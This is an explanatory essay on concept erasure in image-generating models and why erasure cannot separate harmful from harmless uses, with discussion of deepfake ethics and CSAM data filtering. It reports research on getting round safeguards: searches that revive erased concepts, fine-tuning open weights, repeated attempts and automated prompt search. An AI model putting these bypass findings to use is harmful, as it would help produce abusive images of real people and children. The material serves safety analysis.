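# Context-dependent harms from generative AI and the limits of concept erasure

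## What concept erasure does, and what counts as context

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing an image-generating AI model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, a painter's style or a film star's face. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) dates the growth of interest in it to 2023. Its appeal is that nobody can misuse a model to draw something the model cannot draw. That reasoning suits *intrinsic harms*, which follow from what an image shows, whatever the circumstances. Other harms are *context-dependent*, meaning that they depend on facts outside the image, such as whether the person in it agreed to appear or whether somebody passes it off as a news photograph. It is much less clear what erasure can do about these harms, and the question matters because people make so many images. They now create 4 billion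 a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### From prompt and noise to picture

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt, and a long list of random numbers, called noise. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) write this as *x = M(p, z)*, where *M* is the model, *p* the prompt, *z* the noise and *x* the image. The noise changes with each request, so a user who asks twice for a red car in the rain gets two different images.

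Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an open model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A neural network called the denoiser then generates a compressed version of the image, known as a latent. Finally, a decoder expands the finished latent into a full-size picture.

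The denoiser is a network trained on a very large number of captioned images. For each image, software compresses it into a latent, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise present, the software subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats, often for about fifty steps, until a clean latent remains.

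One refinement matters for what follows, because some safety methods work through it. At each step the software runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

*guided estimate = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)*

Engineers call this classifier-free guidance. With α above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely than it otherwise would.

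Many recent generators use a variant called rectified flow. *Paint-Anything* (2026) describes training in which an image's latent is mixed with random noise along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction between them. Generation follows that direction from noise to image. The arithmetic is different, but the user still supplies a prompt and the process still begins with noise.

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold whatever the model has learned, in a form that people can't read. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against picturing them as a database, since nobody can look up the entry for an unwanted idea and delete it. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights of a finished model by training it a little further, usually on a small set of images. Developers use it to remove abilities,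 and users can also use it to add abilities to an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. *Personalization* is a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular subject. Creţu and colleagues report that three to ten pictures are enough and that the training typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

### Editing starts from the user's photograph

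Image editors need no such preparation. The user uploads a photograph and types an instruction, and the model produces a changed version. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) presented a single model that generates images from text, edits supplied images, and keeps a character recognisable through several rounds of edits. The editor in *Mage-Flow* (2026) has the same network and training objective as its generator and starts from the generator's weights. It differs in its inputs, which also include the encoded source photograph alongside the noisy latent that will become the new picture.

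A generator can draw a recognisable person only if training put that person's appearance into the weights. An editor can alter a picture of someone who wasn't in its training data, because the photograph supplies the face. Developers treat fidelity to the photograph as a selling point. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised a model "better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos".

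### What a concept is

Before erasing a concept, one has to define what counts as an instance of it. Creţu and colleagues formally define a concept as a property that an object either has or lacks, together with a function that maps an image to True if it depicts an object with that property and to False otherwise. For the concept "child", the property is being a person under 18 years old. For "wearing glasses", it is having glasses on the face.

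The function's only input is the image. It does not receive the caption under which someone will post the picture, the name of the person who asked for it, or a record of anyone's permission. Human raters or software can act as the function, as long as they see only the image. Some images are hard to judge, but the dispute is still about what the picture shows. In a benchmark of 10,000 images of people that Creţu and colleagues used, 63 were set aside because annotators disagreed on whether they showed a child.

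Some papers define concepts more loosely. Xie and colleagues call a concept a "semantically meaningful and generative unit", and their examples include the Eiffel Tower, violence and freedom. Freedom fits the stricter definition only after someone has decided which visible things count as freedom. Kim and Qi consider erasure successful when a prompt that includes the erased concept does not produce an image typical of it. That is a more modest goal than a model that never produces the concept under any input, and much of the disagreement about whether erasure works comes from the difference between these goals.

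### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest way to intervene is *data filtering*, which removes images of a concept before training so that the model never learns from them. Filtering out a broad concept can work, but it can also block harmless images. Creţu and colleagues recount that another team trained a model on data without people and could not get it to draw any people at all. Narrower filters have worked less well. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained without the images that scored highest for sexual content, but researchers later showed that it still produced sexually explicit pictures. A model can also combine things it learned separately, so it may still produce a combination even if every example of it was removed from the data.

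Concept erasure, in the strict sense, means changing a finished model's weights to suppress a concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes training-based methods, which fine-tune some of the weights, from editing-based methods, which compute new values for them directly. A typical training-based method fine-tunes the model until its response to "Van Gogh" matches the original model's response to "artist". Editing-based methods pursue much the same goal in a single calculation, usually on the layers that connect words to regions of the picture. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies erasure to Flux, a newer flow-based generator, so the approach is not limited to the older design.

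Another approach leaves the weights alone and steers each image as it is generated. Safe latent diffusion extends the guidance formula above with a term that pushes the image away from a description of unsafe content. The strength of the push is hard to set. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a weak push fails to neutralise the unwanted content, while a strong one suppresses harmless features and spoils the picture. Kim and Qi, like many researchers, count such steering as a form of erasure.

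Filters on prompts and outputs sit outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes their use in a commercial product. Language models check the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate safety model then checks the text and any uploaded photographs, as well as the finished picture before the user gets it. One check examines the uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. OpenAI also filters its training data, but the card lists no erasure of concepts from the weights.

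The company tested the whole system with prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images. With the larger of two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked far more (89.1%), only 10.4% led to a harmless picture, and 0.52% got through. Because the prompts were deliberately hard, these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter forbidden images.

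Data filtering, changes to the weights and steering during generation all alter what the model itself produces. A filter on prompts or outputs only blocks requests before they reach the model or pictures before they reach the user. The model keeps its abilities, and a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave the filter out. An advantage of such a filter is that its designer can give it context beyond the image, as OpenAI does when it passes the prompt and the uploaded photograph to the same check.

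### Removing what a model learned, or suppressing what it produces

Bogen and colleagues think the word "erasure" is usually misleading because it suggests that something is gone. They reserve *removal* for methods that take specific data out of the training set and train a new model, or that come with some proof of having nearly the same effect. They call everything else *output suppression*, which makes unwanted outputs less likely or blocks them, while what the model learned may remain. By that standard, an edit to a trained model's weights normally counts as suppression, as does a filter.

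Removing training data also doesn't guarantee the output a developer wants. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain the model at great expense, but the training set might still contain photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books, red and blue would be more thorough, but it would ruin much else.

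*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure that steers a model away from a concept it can still produce from erasure that makes the model much less able to produce it. To test how much survives, the researchers applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten kinds of object and three art styles, and used image classifiers to detect the erased concepts. After one editing-based method, ordinary prompts brought the concept back in only 4.4% of images, but a systematic search for inputs that would revive it raised the figure to 71.2%. A more aggressive method, which looks for ways around the erasure and fine-tunes against them, held that figure to 6.3%. However, it did more damage to unrelated concepts, which classifiers recognised in 52.8% of its images, against 75.0% for the milder method.

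Even the aggressive method, which resisted text prompts, was vulnerable to visual cues. Lu and colleagues had the unedited model carry out the first ten of fifty denoising steps, then had the edited model finish the partly formed image. The erased concept appeared in 21.2% of the results. This weakness matters because many requests now include a photograph.

Later work also suggests that erased concepts can return. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in a first test may reproduce the erased concept when the random noise is different. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that concepts overlap inside the model, so an erased concept returns through related context, while stronger erasure damages related concepts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge stayed in the weights and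 came back after further fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, but it is not yet known whether this holds for models of practical size. Given the results for the aggressive method, Bogen and colleagues' strict distinction probably understates how much some weight edits remove, but these experiments give no reason to treat an edited model as one that never learned the concept.

### Four facts outside the image

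Better methods may well make erasure more thorough, but context raises a separate difficulty: the same image can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Suppose a generator produces a photorealistic image of a car crash at night. It shows a crumpled silver saloon against a barrier, and the broken windscreen hides the driver's face. A film-maker uses the image as a still from a drama. A hoaxer posts it as news of a pile-up that never happened. A car owner sends it to an insurer as proof of damage. A fourth person posts it with a caption that names a real neighbour as the drunk driver.

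Four facts separate these cases. The *subject* is the person or thing the image depicts or is supposed to depict. *Consent* is that person's agreement to the image and to what happens with it. *Claimed provenance* is where the person presenting the image says it came from. *Use* is what someone does with the image and why.

| The same crash picture as | Subject | Consent | Claimed provenance | Use |
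|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film still | An invented character | Nobody to ask | A scene made for a film | Telling a story |
| News fake | Unnamed strangers who do not exist | Nobody to ask | A press photograph | Misleading the public |
| Insurance claim | The claimant's own car | The claimant's own | A photograph of real damage | Obtaining money |
| Smear | A named neighbour | None | A photograph of the neighbour's crash | Ruining a reputation |

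The function in Creţu and colleagues' definition returns True for the concept "car crash" in all four rows, because the image is the same each time. The facts that determine whether the image does harm differ from row to row. Consent is irrelevant to the insurance fraud, because the only person who could object is the one committing it. The insurer is instead deceived by the claim that a camera took the picture. Consent matters a great deal in the smear, because the picture would do no harm if the neighbour had agreed to play the driver in a road-safety campaign and the poster said so. An honest label would also prevent the harm from the news fake, and a watermark recording that a generator made the file could help to expose a dishonest label.

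How people use an output is the part of context that developers can control least. Bogen and colleagues argue that, for unlearning in general, a harmless-looking output can serve a harmful purpose, and that to prevent this a developer would have to anticipate what people will do with outputs in an unlimited number of settings.

The subject is harder to classify because it can lie partly inside the image. If the windscreen were intact and the neighbour's face in plain view, a judge who knew that face could say from the picture alone whom it shows. A *likeness*, meaning the face, body or voice by which others can recognise a real person, can therefore serve as a concept. Creţu and colleagues include this case by extending their labelling function to the identity of the person depicted, and Xie and colleagues show the actor Emma Watson among their examples of successful erasure. The judge still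 needs to have seen the neighbour before, because anyone else would see only a driver, who might be real or invented.

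## The argument that erasure cannot select by context

The problem with the car-crash picture is general. No choice of concept to erase can separate the harmful uses of an image from the harmless ones, however good the erasure method is.

### The argument in steps

Let *x* be an image. Let *k* be the facts outside it that bear on harm, such as consent, claimed provenance and use.

1. A concept, as defined earlier, is a function of the image alone. Call it *L(x)*, which is either True or False.
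2. A context-dependent harm is a function of the image and the outside facts together. Call it *H(x, k)*, which is True when harm results.
3. For at least one image there are two sets of facts, *k₁* and *k₂*, such that *H(x, k₁)* is True and *H(x, k₂)* is False. The crash picture is such an image, with the smear as *k₁* and the film still as *k₂*.
4. Suppose some concept matched the harm exactly, so that *L(x) = H(x, k)* for every image and every set of facts. For the crash picture, *L(x)* would then have to be both True and False, which is impossible. So no concept matches the harm.
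5. If a developer erases a concept that covers the crash picture, the film-maker and the smearer both lose it. If the developer erases a concept that doesn't cover it, both keep it.

Erasing a more specific concept, such as "car crash at night with no face visible", would spare many other crash pictures. However, whether an image fits the concept still depends only on the image, so the film-maker's copy and the smearer's copy either both fit or both don't. The same is true of any combination of concepts built with "and", "or" and "not".

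The argument assumes that erasure works perfectly, so it doesn't rest on the experiments in which erased concepts came back. But its conclusion is limited, because step 3 requires only one image with one harmless use, and almost any harm has some far-fetched exception. If harmless uses are rare, a concept can still match a harm closely enough for practical purposes. A developer therefore needs to know how many harmless images users would lose for each harm prevented.

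### The price of blanket removal

As an illustration, suppose people send a generator 1,000 requests for a certain kind of image, and erasure stops 95% of them regardless of purpose. If 90% of the requests would lead to harm, erasure prevents 855 harms and blocks 95 harmless images. If only 1% would, it prevents an average of 9.5 harms and blocks an average of 940.5 harmless images.

| Harmful share | Harms stopped | Harms that still occur | Harmless images lost | Harmless images lost per harm stopped |
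|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 45 | 95 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 475 | 1 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 940.5 | 99 |

If a share *h* of *N* requests is harmful and erasure has effectiveness *e*, erasure stops *N × e × h* harms and loses *N × e × (1 − h)* harmless images. It therefore loses *(1 − h) / h* harmless images for each harm it stops. Effectiveness cancels out, so a more effective method stops more harms and loses more harmless images in the same proportion.

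Whether erasure is worthwhile also depends on how bad the harm is. If preventing one harm is worth *D* times as much as keeping one harmless image, erasure is worthwhile when *D* is greater than *(1 − h) / h*. When the harmful share, *h*, is 90%, the threshold is one ninth, which almost any real harm would exceed. When it is 1%, the threshold is 99. A doubtful insurance claim may not meet that threshold, but a convincing sexual picture of a real person could well matter more than 99 lost harmless pictures, especially if the people who wanted them could get something similar elsewhere.

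Two simplifications in the table make erasure look better than it would be in practice. First, the table assumes that each person makes only one attempt. Creţu and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts as *1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*, where *r* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With *r* at 5%, someone who tries fourteen times has a slightly better than even chance of getting the picture, and a person set on harm may be more willing to keep trying than a film-maker with other options. Second, the table counts only requests for the erased concept, although erasure tends to damage related concepts too.

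The argument shows that there is a limit to how selective erasure can be. It does not settle whether removing a whole kind of image is worth the loss, and the answer will differ from one kind to another.

### Fair copying and ordinary emails

Copyright is a good test of the argument because whether copying is legal depends on its context. In the United States, *fair use* is a defence that permits some copying of protected works, and courts decide it on the facts of each case, including the effect on the market for the original. For example, someone might use a generated drawing of Mickey Mouse in a critical essay about Disney, or print the same drawing on T-shirts that compete with Disney's own.

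Bogen and colleagues conclude that none of the unlearning methods they describe can distinguish a transformative fair use from a use that merely replaces the original in the market. To make that distinction, a developer would have to know how someone will use the picture, and generative AI systems typically lack this information. Even courts struggle with this distinction. Some of the relevant facts may be visible in the picture, such as whether it is a parody, but its effect on the market is not.

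The problem with Spiderman costumes has also occurred in a real model. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, could still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training set included personal photographs of the character.

Context matters for text as well. A chatbot's explanation of a single chemical reaction may be harmless on its own but complete the recipe for a toxic molecule if the user already has the rest. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare generative AI with the personal computer, which nobody can make incapable of aiding a crime without making it much less useful. They still regard unlearning as one useful tool among several, and suggest that regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts.

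Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply similar reasoning to the misuse of language models. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text resembles any other work email, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write any emails. They would rather put most defences where attackers use the outputs. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades and work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

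They make exceptions for content that is problematic however it is used, giving AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text or images as examples. The second example fits less well. According to Bogen and colleagues, even a close copy may be lawful if it comments on the original, and someone who generates an image of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability.

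Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then changed their minds after a reader objected. A model has no information about whether the person in a requested nude agreed to it, so it can refuse the non-consensual ones only by refusing them all. They still consider refusing all nudes a worthwhile trade-off, though refusing all emails is hard to justify. The calculation above gives the same result if the harmful share is higher for nudes than for emails, or if the harm is worse.

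*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the wider system or the setting where people use it. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept a blanket refusal of nudes. Both positions are compatible with the formal argument, which rules out selective erasure but gives no reason to avoid crude erasure that loses little legitimate use.

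### When some of the context reaches the developer

One objection is that the system sometimes receives some of the context. A user may type the neighbour's full name and ask for something that looks like a police photograph. Another may upload the neighbour's portrait. Let *s* stand for everything the system receives, including the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the account history. A safeguard that uses *s* can treat two requests for the same image differently if their prompts or uploads differ.

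Account history may be especially informative. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator reviewing an account can consider hundreds of requests together, and can use an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, but it is possible only where the company runs the model itself, and it happens after the fact.

The user writes the prompt, which weakens this objection. A careful fraudster asks for a crumpled silver saloon and doesn't mention the insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an equivalent in disinformation, where someone has a model summarise news stories accurately and adds the misleading context later. If the film-maker and the fraudster send identical requests from similar accounts, the formal argument applies again, with *s* in place of *x*.

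Uploads are harder to avoid, because a user who wants a convincing likeness of the neighbour has to supply a photograph if the generator never learned the neighbour's face. The upload is good evidence that the picture involves a real person, but it doesn't show whether that person agreed. Erasure in the strict sense doesn't use that evidence, though a filter can.

### Adding a record of consent

A developer could also collect the missing fact. For example, people could register which uses of their likeness they permit, and the system could check the register before it releases a picture. The decision would then depend on both the image and the record, so the formal argument would no longer apply where consent alone decides whether there is harm. Bogen and colleagues' discussion of fair use leaves this possibility open, since they say that systems typically lack the necessary context at present.

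However, this is a reason to keep the model's abilities and control access to them. If a developer erases a person's likeness, that person can't use it either. The system must also recognise people to look up their wishes. Bogen and colleagues notice a similar tension in filters, since a filter that blocks Spiderman has to contain information about what he looks like.

Consent records also have to be specific. Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that agreeing to a sexual act is not agreeing to a picture of it, and gives the example of hidden cameras in holiday lets. By the same reasoning, a person who agrees to appear in a friend's birthday card hasn't agreed to appear in an advertisement.

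Even specific consent may not make a deepfake acceptable. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) imagines a politician's campaign team that secretly commissions a fake recording of its own candidate insulting a minority, in order to raise ethnic tension and win votes. The candidate agrees, and the recording is clearly recognisable as a deepfake, but it is still wrong because of the campaign's purpose. A consent register would approve the recording because the candidate consented, even though it harms other people.

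### Harms with few innocent counterparts

A third objection is that the formal argument is correct but doesn't matter much. For some context-dependent harms, so few images of the same kind are harmless that a developer can remove the whole kind and lose little. For example, most people who ask a tool to undress a photograph of a clothed woman probably don't have her agreement. A few may, such as a model editing her own portfolio, so step 3 of the argument is true, but they have other ways to get what they want.

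This is the strongest objection to any claim that erasure is useless against context-dependent harms. The erased concept could be narrower than nudity in general, since innocent nudes in painting or medicine need not involve a recognisable real person. Erasing it would still affect some innocent requests, as the formal argument shows, but the calculation shows that this may not matter.

It is hard to know what proportion of the images are harmful, because a developer can count requests and inspect outputs but seldom learns what people did with the images afterwards. The proportion also depends on what counts as harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a sexual image of a real person harms her only when somebody shares it, or whether making it without her agreement already wrongs her. On the first view, images that stay on their makers' computers are harmless, and blocking them counts against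 erasure. On the second, those images count as harmful too.

### Whether an unshared sexual deepfake wrongs its subject

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake video of an acquaintance, she never finds out, and nobody else can ever see it. Most people would say that making the video is wrong, but that a private sexual fantasy about the same woman is normally permissible. Yet it is hard to find a morally relevant difference between the two, because a video that nobody discovers can't embarrass her or damage her reputation. The philosopher Carl Öhman called this puzzle the "pervert's dilemma".

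Öhman answers that a single video, considered in isolation, is no worse than the fantasy, but that the practice as a whole is wrong because of its role in the inequality between women and men. Benn cites a 2019 study by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of these used women's faces. On Öhman's view, nobody could pick out the wrongful videos one at a time. A blanket measure might suit the problem better, since it acts on the practice as a whole.

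Benn is sympathetic to arguments about the harm to women as a group, but objects that they don't explain why the woman in the video has a complaint of her own. The more familiar appeals to defamation and privacy don't explain it either. Defamation involves a damaging lie that makes a person look depraved or ridiculous, and a fake image of a child being abused doesn't make the child look depraved or ridiculous. Privacy doesn't quite fit because the maker can start from a public photograph and reveals nothing about the subject's actual private life.

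Benn bases the complaint on consent instead. Taking a sexual photograph of someone requires their consent, in part because the photograph identifies them. A deepfake also identifies its subject, so making one requires consent too, and making one without it wrongs the subject even if nobody shares it.

A defender of Öhman can reply that a fantasy is also about an identifiable person, and nobody thinks it requires consent. The consent view therefore needs a reason to treat a picture differently. Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, offers one using a *Star Trek* episode in which an engineer uses a simulator to create responsive copies of his colleagues, including a sexualised version of one of them. Imagining a colleague creates nothing outside the mind, but the simulation turns the fantasy into an object that the engineer can operate and alter. Young proposes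 a presumptive right against the unauthorised creation of such interactive copies. The proposal doesn't directly cover still pictures, which aren't interactive, although they too are objects outside the mind.

De Ruiter reaches a similar conclusion about consent through a different argument. De Ruiter argues that deepfakes are not wrong in themselves, since the technique can serve good ends, as when campaigners against malaria used it to make David Beckham appear to speak nine languages. Whether a particular deepfake is wrong depends on whether the subject would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intends. The subject's objection matters most because our faces and voices are central to who we are, both to ourselves and to others. From this de Ruiter derives a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to make realistic footage of us that we would object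 to.

De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its subject even if nobody else saw it. Öhman's case is similar, except that the subject never sees it either. The testimony in De Ruiter's article comes from women who discovered videos of themselves and describe shock and a loss of control. It is strong evidence that discovery is harmful, but it doesn't show whether a video that stays hidden wrongs its subject. If the underlying interest is in how other people see us, a hidden video may not affect it. One could then condemn sharing without consent and remain unsure about private creation.

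*Deepfakes at face value* (2026) addresses that gap by arguing that deepfakes can be wrong even when they cause no harm, because people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others may use their image. Similarly, a trespasser who walks through an empty house and leaves no trace has still done something the owner was entitled to forbid. The comparison is imperfect, since people don't own their appearance the way they own a house, and nobody needs permission to remember a face. But it explains how a hidden act can wrong someone.

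This last view seems the most plausible of those that condemn the hidden video, although it relies on a right that a sceptic may not grant. The hidden case matters less in practice than in philosophy, because a real file can leak or be found. Lawmakers have to decide about creation as well as sharing. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue for criminalising the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes and respond to the arguments against doing so.

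If the consent view is right, a sexual deepfake made without consent wrongs its subject as soon as it is made, regardless of how it is used or where it is said to come from. Many more requests then count as harmful, which strengthens the case for blanket removal. But consent is still a fact outside the image. The same picture may or may not wrong its subject, depending on whether she agreed to it, so step 3 still holds.

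Benn's position also requires consent from anyone whose photograph the maker used, even if that person is unrecognisable in the result. Two indistinguishable pictures could then differ morally because only one began with a photograph of a real person, and no judge could tell which from the pictures alone.

Step 3 fails for sexual images of identifiable children. Benn concludes that such pornography always wrongs the child it depicts, because a child cannot consent. No change in the outside facts could therefore make the image harmless.

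## Sexual images of children, a harm fixed by the content

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images of sexually explicit conduct that involve a person under 18, is the clearest case of an intrinsic harm. If Benn is right that such an image always wrongs the child it depicts, neither a label nor a private purpose can make it acceptable. An honest "made with AI" label would correct a viewer's beliefs about where the image came from, but the child's complaint does not depend on those beliefs.

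In the notation of the previous section, *H(x, k)* is True for every *k* when *x* is a sexual image of a child, so a concept can match the harm exactly. The harmful share is also at or near 100%, so removing exactly these images would deprive people of almost nothing legitimate. Any failure of erasure here would therefore have practical causes.

Police officers and content moderators handle such images lawfully, and this is justified because their work protects children, but the image still wrongs the child it depicts. Age is a harder problem. A concept is based on appearance, and a 19-year-old may look 16, so a filter can block a picture of an adult who consented. UK lawmakers also addressed apparent age in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. One of its offences, which had not come into force by August 2026, covers pornographic images of real people in which somebody is, or pretends to be,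 under 16. A court would ask what a reasonable person would think after considering the image and any accompanying sound or information.

According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), AI-generated CSAM often features real children, including past victims of abuse and children the offender knows. Offenders also use it to groom and blackmail children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material online and works to remove it, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

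### Children who do not exist

The argument from consent applies only when there is a child whom the image could wrong. The usual arguments against pictures of wholly invented children concern effects on real children instead. The UK Government factsheet warns that AI-generated material normalises abuse, and that its growing volume could make real victims harder to identify. An investigator who can't tell a generated child from a real one may waste time searching for somebody who doesn't exist. The difficulty of identifying victims is a good argument against photorealistic images but a weak one against cartoons. Normalisation would count against cartoons too, but it is a claim about how images change viewers, and the factsheet offers no evidence for it.

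Countries disagree about which images should be illegal. Creţu and colleagues note that the terminology and penalties for drawings and cartoons vary, and that lawyers still debate the status of some AI-generated material. In the UK it is illegal to make, possess or distribute a sexual "pseudo-photograph" of a child, an image that looks like a photograph however it was made. A separate law on "prohibited images" covers pictures that don't look like photographs.

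This dispute matters little to the technical question. Anyone can see whether a picture is a drawing or looks like a photograph, so a developer could define the unwanted concept to include drawings or leave them out. Creţu and colleagues include paintings and digital art in their definition of a child, because a model can apply what it learned from art to realistic pictures.

### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

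LAION removed known CSAM from at least one very large public dataset, LAION-5B, by matching keywords and digital fingerprints of catalogued images. This step is necessary, but a model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them without having seen an abuse image. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two.

Based on this reasoning, Thorn, which develops technology to protect children, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology, advise developers to keep children out of training data that contains adult sexual content, among other measures. Many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, pledged in 2024 to follow their recommendations. When Creţu and colleagues began their study, nobody had assessed whether filtering out children would prevent a model from producing CSAM. They chose to filter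 out children rather than sexually explicit conduct because "person under 18" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct".

### Finding every child in a training set

Training sets are too large to check by hand at a reasonable cost, so the researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors on two hand-labelled samples. Some detectors estimate ages from faces, others search captions for words such as "toddler", and others use an AI model to detect whether the picture contains a child. The best detector combined a list of 556 child-related terms with an AI model that uses both the picture and its caption. It found 93.9% of the images of children in a sample from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The best method that used captions alone found 58.8%.

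The winning detector also flagged 35% of the images without children. Because those images are much more common than images with children, about two-thirds of everything it flagged showed no child. Some of these errors come from crude word matching, where a search for "brat" also finds "celebration". A detector that missed 6% of children would still miss millions in a collection of two billion images. The researchers calculate that labelling such a collection one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A company could shorten this by paying to run many machines at once.

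### Counting attempts

A filter that misses some children might still make CSAM very hard to produce. To measure how hard, Creţu and colleagues borrowed an approach from cryptography, in which researchers define a game and calculate the attacker's chance of winning it. In this game the attacker wins by obtaining an image with the properties they want. The difficulty builds on the earlier formula for repeated attempts, in which *r* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It is the smallest *n* for which

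*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α*

where *α* is the chance of success the attacker wants overall. The researchers set it at 95%. With *r* at 0.2, thirteen attempts give a 94.5% chance of at least one success and fourteen give 95.6%, so the difficulty is 14.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance overall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When *r* is small, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *r*, so if a defence makes success ten times less likely, an attacker only needs ten times as many attempts. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer should choose a period it considers secure, such as 20 years, and check that an attacker would need at least that long. If each attempt took ten seconds, 20 years would allow about 63 million attempts, so *r* could be no more than about one in 21 million. That is a demanding standard, but these attackers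 already break the law and may have plenty of time.

### What the filtered models still produced

Experiments on real CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, this proxy combines a child with something else that alters the person's appearance. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion models on CC3M (2.3 million images) and LAION-Face (34.3 million web images containing faces). For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering, keeping the other training conditions the same.

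The filter removed just over a quarter of each collection. The researchers estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. The best detector was too expensive to use on LAION-Face, and the one they used instead found only 87.3% of the images of children. People then rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses, and the researchers counted a rating of "slightly confident" or higher as a success.

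Filtering made the proxy only slightly harder to produce. With the researchers' own prompts, an attacker needed 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model, or success rates of roughly 23% and 30% per attempt. An automated search for better prompts reduced the number of attempts to 9 and 7. The model trained on more data was easier to misuse, which is discouraging for commercial models trained on billions of images.

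The filter had a larger effect on apparent age. On average, raters judged the children in the unfiltered models' images to be about seven and a half, and those in the filtered models' images to be about 15 when the researchers used their own prompts. After adjusting for style and image quality, Creţu and colleagues estimated a difference of six years or more, even with the automated search. However, a 15-year-old is still a child, so a sexual image of one is still CSAM.

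With an open-weight model, the modest difficulty that filtering adds almost disappears. After brief further training on images of children, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more. The age difference shrank to about three years. Filtering also had no detectable effect on how well personalization could reproduce a particular child's likeness, though that test relied on only five raters, all from the researchers' circle.

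Filtering with a perfect detector cannot secure a model whose weights are public, because somebody can teach the model a concept it never encountered. Researchers tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon released after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. Prompts alone never produced the character, but after brief fine-tuning on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "small cat", which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. They still got 85 out of 100, but they also had to fine-tune the text encoder.

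The results are less bleak for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Creţu and colleagues tested training-data filtering alone, whereas commercial services also check prompts and finished pictures. Suppose that *r* is 22% and that an output filter independently stops 99% of the pictures that would have succeeded. The rate falls to 0.22%, and the attacker needs about 1,360 attempts. During those attempts, the filter blocks about 300 pictures, any of which would give the company a reason to close the account. Filtering the training data helps lower the rate, but the output filter lowers it much more.

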